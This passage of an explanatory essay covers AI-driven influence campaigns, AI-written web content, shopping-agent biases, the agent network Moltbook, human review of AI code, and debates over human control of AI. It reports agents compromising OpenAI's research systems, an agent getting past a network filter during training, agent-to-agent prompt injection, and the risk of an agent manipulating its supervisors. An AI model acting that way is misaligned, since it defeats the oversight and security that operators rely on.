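| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
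| An actor linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| A Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic | Daily programmes on a local radio station | 4 |

The radio station had the highest rating in the table because it already had listeners. The French agency produced thousands of articles in about 20 languages, but most of the ones Anthropic identified got little visible response.

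Such campaigns may be able to do more than these cases show. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience. It can't follow content once it leaves Claude, and it knows only about the operations it caught. The operators also used Anthropic's weaker models, not Fable or Mythos.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to a Russian network who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of the tweets on different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57, on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both, so OpenAI concludes that the difference in views was probably due to the accounts' followings.

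A campaign can also reach people through news outlets that already have an audience. OpenAI describes another operation that had little success on Facebook but placed articles by "Manuel Godsin", apparently an invented academic, on African news sites. An editor who checked Godsin's background could have rejected the articles.

### Text published and text read

AI now writes much of the new material online, though estimates depend on what researchers count. The marketing firm Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI's share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, but has stayed at around half since early 2025. Graphite counts articles of mixed authorship as AI-written, although its detectors seldom classified any as mixed.

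Pew Research Center examined a July 2026 sample of 10,000 web pages of all kinds and ages. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*.

Detectors make mistakes in both directions. If AI wrote a share s of the texts, and a detector wrongly flags a share f of human texts and misses a share m of AI texts, it will flag

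s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

of the total. Graphite's summary, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans Do*, puts both error rates below 2%. If both were 2% and AI wrote half of the articles, the errors would cancel out and the detector would flag exactly half.

A detector's false positives matter more when AI text is rare. Pew Research Center found signs of AI on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, compared with about 10% of .com pages. Its detector also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so the .edu and .gov results could all be false positives. But detectors may miss AI text when operators ask the model to remove the usual marks of AI writing.

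All these figures measure how much text is published. Like bot traffic, that is a poor measure of influence, because people read only a small part of what is published. If half of new articles come from AI, but a human-written article gets nine times as many readers as an AI one, AI produces only 10% of what people read. Elite Content Marketer's *AI content detection statistics* reports that AI generated 14% of the articles that rank in Google's search results. That is closer to what people read, but the source is a marketing page, and an article can rank without being read.

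### Assistants that choose for people

An agent can affect what someone does without persuading her of anything. If the workshop owner asks for a pump and her agent shows her only one, she doesn't see the offers from the other three shops. The same happens when an assistant answers a question using two news sites and leaves out a third.

Small biases can have a large total effect. Suppose an assistant makes one purchase a month for each of ten million users, and a change to its ranking alters one purchase in 20. That changes half a million purchases a month without changing any user's mind about a product.

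Experiments have found such biases. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues let AI models shop on a mock website and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The models favoured products in the top row and those the site endorsed, and tended to avoid those marked as sponsored. Small changes to a product's description could raise its share of sales considerably. The agents in Microsoft's simulated market favoured businesses that replied first.

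People also tend to choose what appears at the top of a page, but their choices vary more than a model's. When millions of customers use the same model, a seller who finds out what it tends to choose can win many of them at once. The maker of the assistant has even more influence, since it can change the ranking or sell places in it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about politics, where model makers could decide which positions their systems will argue for.

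Outsiders can try to influence AI assistants through their training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the network mainly targets the crawlers that collect text for language models. If this works, one set of articles could affect the answers that many people get from an assistant they trust.

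### Moltbook

Agents can also influence each other directly. The largest public attempt to let them do so is Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network intended only for AI agents, which opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote through an API, while people mostly watch.

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that Moltbook's homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, an average of fewer than five posts and comments per registered agent. Attention was also extremely unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

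Agents did react to each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes. Their later posts also moved away from their assigned personalities. Hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies, although agents usually stopped responding instead of escalating a quarrel.

Other researchers doubt that this amounts to a society. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued or returned each other's attention, and that votes carried little information. These findings are compatible with MoltNet's, because an upvote can be a poor guide to a post's quality and still affect what the agent that receives it writes next. *Form Without Function* attributes much of the agents' behaviour to their instructions. Their behaviour changed overnight when the strict rules in these instructions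 changed, but they largely ignored the milder guidance.

It is unclear how much people directed the activity on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interaction, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) disputes the agents' independence. The agents' owners write files that define, in varying detail, each one's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People also got around the check meant to admit only agents, and used the site for spam and prompt injection. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a model had produced a striking post unprompted, an owner had asked for it, or a person had written it.

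Prompt injection may be the most effective way for one agent to influence another, because it requires no argument. A hidden instruction that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on many others. Agents that share a task can cooperate far more closely than those on Moltbook, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Attention, distrust and removal

AI can hold a million conversations at once only if a million people are willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. At that rate, a campaign would pay £2.8 million to talk to a million people. If the effect faded as it did in the experiments, a shift of about two points in their opinions would remain after ten months. Campaigns that don't pay people have to compete for their attention with everything else they might read, including other campaigns' AI posts.

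People may also learn to ignore material they think comes from AI, but there is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. General distrust would also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues expect that people might accuse real users of being bots, retreat into private groups, or listen mainly to celebrities and established media. Proof of personhood could help little-known people be believed.

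Platforms and AI companies remove many of the accounts they find. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who admitted in a report that platforms had taken down almost 200 accounts within days of the start of a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit view counts. But bans by AI companies have limits. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and the Chinese operation could run open models on its own machines.

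In all nine of Anthropic's cases, the influence was meant to serve people: a government, a party, a paying client or the operator's own cause. The French agency's sites supported opposing political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. Agents sometimes deceive people without such a client. One used fake identities in AISI's security exercise, for example, but people had set that task too. Persuasive agents will probably give the most influence to those who already have large audiences or control popular assistants, though such agents could also help a small charity that can't afford canvassers.

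An agent pursuing its own ends might need to persuade only the people who supervise it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk but do not test it. Limited attention and small followings would offer little protection, because supervisors have to read what the agent writes.

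## What still depends on people

The workshop owner still does several things that her agent can't. She fits the pump, because the agent has no hands. She owes the shop the money, because the law recognises her and not the agent. She controls the laptop and the bank card that the agent uses, and can take both away. Some customers bring their dishwashers to her because they like dealing with her.

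These roles rest on ability, law, physical control and preference, and different changes could end each one. Those that rest on ability are the least secure. For example, traders who quoted prices on exchange floors lost that work once programs did it faster. Where a role rests on law, a better machine wouldn't change who owes a shop money, although a new law could.

### Waiting for people

The formula for dividing a job among copies also works for a job that people and agents share. If people's steps take a fraction h of the original time, and agents do the rest s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

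1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people's steps take 20% of the time a task needs and everything else runs 50 times faster, the whole task runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50), or about 4.6, times faster. Infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 5. If people did their steps twice as fast and the agents stayed at 50 times, it would rise to 8.6, so a company in this position gains more by helping its staff work faster than by buying a faster model.

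People do a much larger share of the work in a repair workshop. Suppose a repair takes an hour, including 15 minutes for ordering a pump and writing the invoice. An agent that did those two tasks 50 times faster would shorten the repair to just over 45 minutes.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this effect in software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one with a similarly active developer a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

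| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. If AI's output C and human effort H had equal weight, it would correspond to

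output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged, twice as much code would then raise output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

Waiting for people may not explain the whole pattern. AI tools can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines may not contain 17 times as much useful work. Demand may also be a limit. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users just haven't found them yet.

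People still steer agents during the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. Yet researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged these sessions, and some interventions may have been researchers changing their minds rather than correcting or helping an agent. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

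This role could shrink quickly. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

### Code review at one company

The speed-up formula assumes that people keep doing their steps, but a company can also drop those steps. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of changes each completed, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records from 802 developers there. Output per developer doubled after ten months. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing the changes grew to only 1.5 times.

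The company kept up mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

By these figures, people were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. Many of the human reviews were brief, and about half of all changes got a person's approval without comment.

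He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. However, these measures can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had new code, enthusiastic managers and no limit on AI spending, so other companies may not speed up as much.

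People reviewed code mainly because they found faults that software missed. Human review began to decline before anyone had shown that automated reviewers were as good, because there was too much code to read. Some companies have gone further, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It also reports the opposing view, that people must remain accountable at every step. Companies have a legal reason to check their code, because they may be liable for the harm it causes, but the law seldom requires a person to do the checking.

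### When a person makes the result worse

A person in the process is useful only if she improves the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, or about five points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

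*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which AI alone was right 73% of the time, a person alone 55%, and the two together 69%. A person could cause that four-point drop by overruling the AI in 20 of 100 cases, correcting eight mistakes and introducing 12. To improve on the AI's results, she has to know when it is wrong, which is hard if she is worse at the task.

An earlier analysis by the same team, from 2024, found that the result of combining a person with an AI depended on which was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was. As models improve, people will be stronger at fewer tasks, and requiring a person to approve every answer could then make more answers wrong.

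People did better with AI when the two handled different parts of a task. The workshop owner might let her agent compare prices while she examines the old pump, instead of both doing each job and then resolving their disagreements. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data whether dividing the work caused the improvement. Only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage.

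These experiments score performance against a fixed measure, such as the number of correct answers. Some of the owner's decisions, like whether an old dishwasher is worth repairing, have no correct answer apart from what she and her customer want. A model might predict their preferences well, but they could still change their minds.

### What law and taste reserve for people

Because agents can't own property or be sued, every contract needs a person or company that is legally responsible for it. This role doesn't depend on human skill, so better models won't end it. But it can shrink to signing documents without reading them.

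European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions, such as a refusal of credit, made solely by software. A lender can't get around the rule by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Legislators could weaken these rules, especially if lenders complain that foreign competitors are faster and cheaper.

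People can keep some work because others prefer to deal with a person, even where machines are clearly better. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, yet people still pay to watch humans play. Patients may want to hear bad news from a doctor, and some of the workshop's customers will want to talk to the owner.

Such preferences are harder to satisfy online, where a customer may not know who is answering. The users who argued with AI accounts on Reddit thought they were talking to people. Proof of personhood could help those who care about the difference. But a customer who prefers a human adviser at $20 an hour may accept an agent if the human costs $100. People who have lost their income to automation may also struggle to pay for human service, even if they want it.

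### Agents that hire people

Physical work is still difficult for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists reasoning about physical space among the things that leading systems did poorly in February 2026. An agent that needs physical work done can hire someone to do it.

RentAHuman, a website that opened that month, was designed for this. Agents can post tasks and book workers through an API or MCP. The site soon claimed 539,000 registered workers, but in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found only 303 public listings on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through the API or MCP, although a person could have been behind any of them. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker slots filled.

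The median listing had 29 applications, so willing workers were easy to find. One of the researchers applied for a small task, which was to follow a public Instagram page, and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid.

In late May, people were still using the site mainly to hire other people, if its labels are right. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare (2026) examined in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, 676 were labeled as coming from a person and 72 from an agent or bot. The 72 were posted under only 20 different names. Nearly half of the 779 listings asked for some physical action, and requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. YeckehZaare also searched two rival sites and found only one listing in total.

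Agents may have posted more of these listings than were labelled as theirs. In Mehta and Deshkumar's February data, all 99 listings that came through the API or MCP were labelled as posted by humans. Neither study had data on whether workers finished the tasks and got paid, so there is still no good estimate of how much physical work agents buy.

When an agent hires a worker, the legal employer is a person or company. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' shop, hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them (Fortune, 2026). On RentAHuman, the employer is harder to identify. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) suggests that the other party to the contract could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform.

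People can be needed for physical work without having control over it. Someone who photographs a building for $25 may not know who wants the picture or why, and if she refuses, the requester may have 28 other applicants. Workers would have more power if they had a rare skill or refused together. Repairing a dishwasher in a cramped kitchen may remain human work for some time because every kitchen is different, but cheaper and more capable robots would reduce the need for people there too.

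### Stopping the agents

People can also stop agents. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. Most of its experiments on Astra-class models before 7 August were meant to test new safety and security measures.

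On 7 August, OpenAI restricted the Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models' use of chips fell by 59.2%, but other models' use rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%, so the restriction did not slow OpenAI's training much overall.

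Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a network filter during training. The Astra series continued after the wider pause, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available for Andon Labs' business trial published in December.

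These pauses are good evidence that owners could still stop agents on their own machines. OpenAI could do so because it controlled the hardware and had staff willing to interrupt valuable work. But there is no public evidence that any agent tried to prevent a pause, so the pauses did not test whether agents can resist. They also would not have affected an agent running an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

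Owners also have to know which models to stop, and OpenAI at first overlooked one version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The companies decided for themselves when to pause and resume. A company that expected a competitor to keep its agents running might wait longer before stopping its own.

Stopping a training run is also easier than stopping an agent that customers rely on. If the workshop's bookings, orders and invoices all go through one agent, the owner can still cancel it, but she may lose a week's work while she sorts out what it was doing. Banks and hospitals would find it much harder. Their managers might keep the legal right and the technical means to switch an agent off, yet hardly ever be able to do so without causing too much disruption.

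### Normal technology or gradual disempowerment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which changed factories only after owners had spent decades reorganising them. A new ability first has to become a useful product. Organisations then have to change how they work, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

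Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control a system without outthinking it. Companies can limit what an agent is allowed to do, monitor it and prepare ways to shut it down. They expect people to spend more of their time specifying and supervising work as machines take over more tasks. Companies have a commercial reason to keep control of their AI systems, because a system they can't control will make expensive mistakes.

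Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues are less hopeful. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI gradually does more of this work, because each organisation that uses it gains an advantage.
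3. Governments and companies then have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. The changes reinforce each other. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can use some of it to lobby for rules that favour more automation.

People could still vote, own shares and sit on company boards throughout this process, but they would have less and less effect on what happens.

The argument's weakest point is the third step. Voters can tax companies that no longer need workers, and shareholders remain entitled to the profits. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing a large workforce. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Norway's case suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's work. However,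 Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own government, and the argument is about a future in which they might not.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to tell formal authority from effective control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People therefore need to be able to set and change their goals, observe what is happening, decide what to do and act on it. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the organisation must work towards compatible ends. Chin and colleagues add that control has levels, so people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it.

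At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers still controlled the company's direction because they could set goals and stop changes from going out. But they had lost some control over the details. Nearly a third of the changes had no human review, so managers depended on automated review to know what was in that code.

This case supports Narayanan and Kapoor on speed, because even a company with unlimited AI spending took ten months to double its output. It gives less support to their expectation that people will move into supervision. Reviewers had more to do, but they looked at a smaller share of the work, and the company suffered no obvious harm that would have made it change course. Many small decisions like this may be enough to produce the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but we can't tell from one software company whether governments would make similar decisions.

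A better test would measure how often people change or reject what AI proposes, and whether the results improve when they do. If supervisors still catch important errors as AI does more work, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right. A high approval rate alone would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the work is good or that supervisors have stopped reading it.

### People with strong agents and people without

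Even if people stay in control of AI, some may gain far more from it than others. In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues distinguish between whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. These advantages multiply. If a weaker agent finds two good suppliers a day and a better one finds three, a company with a hundred of the better agents finds 300 a day, while a workshop with one weaker agent finds two.

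AI use can vary widely even within one company. By mid-August 2026, the median user among OpenAI's researchers was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The researchers didn't have to pay for this themselves, but a repair workshop would, and it could hardly afford either amount.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier tools because people can delegate whole tasks to them and because agents compete directly with each other. A faster laptop helps the workshop owner write a better letter to her supplier, but the supplier's agent could negotiate with her and a thousand other workshops at once, with records of what each had accepted before. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker model got worse prices and apparently didn't notice, so people with weaker agents may not ask for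 better ones.

Agents could also reduce inequality. A large company already has buyers, lawyers and accountants, so an agent that can read a contract may help the workshop owner more. Sharp and colleagues expect that falling prices could make adequate agents widely available, even if the best ones stay expensive. An adequate agent is enough for many tasks, such as finding the cheapest of four pumps, where a stronger agent couldn't improve on the result.

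They also suggest public agents that fill in forms and claim benefits for people who find the paperwork difficult. Such an agent would still need access to the government's systems, the person's records and perhaps her bank account. The organisations that control this access could refuse a public agent or give it a slower connection than their own. They could also charge a fee, which a large company could afford more easily than a charity that helps people claim benefits.
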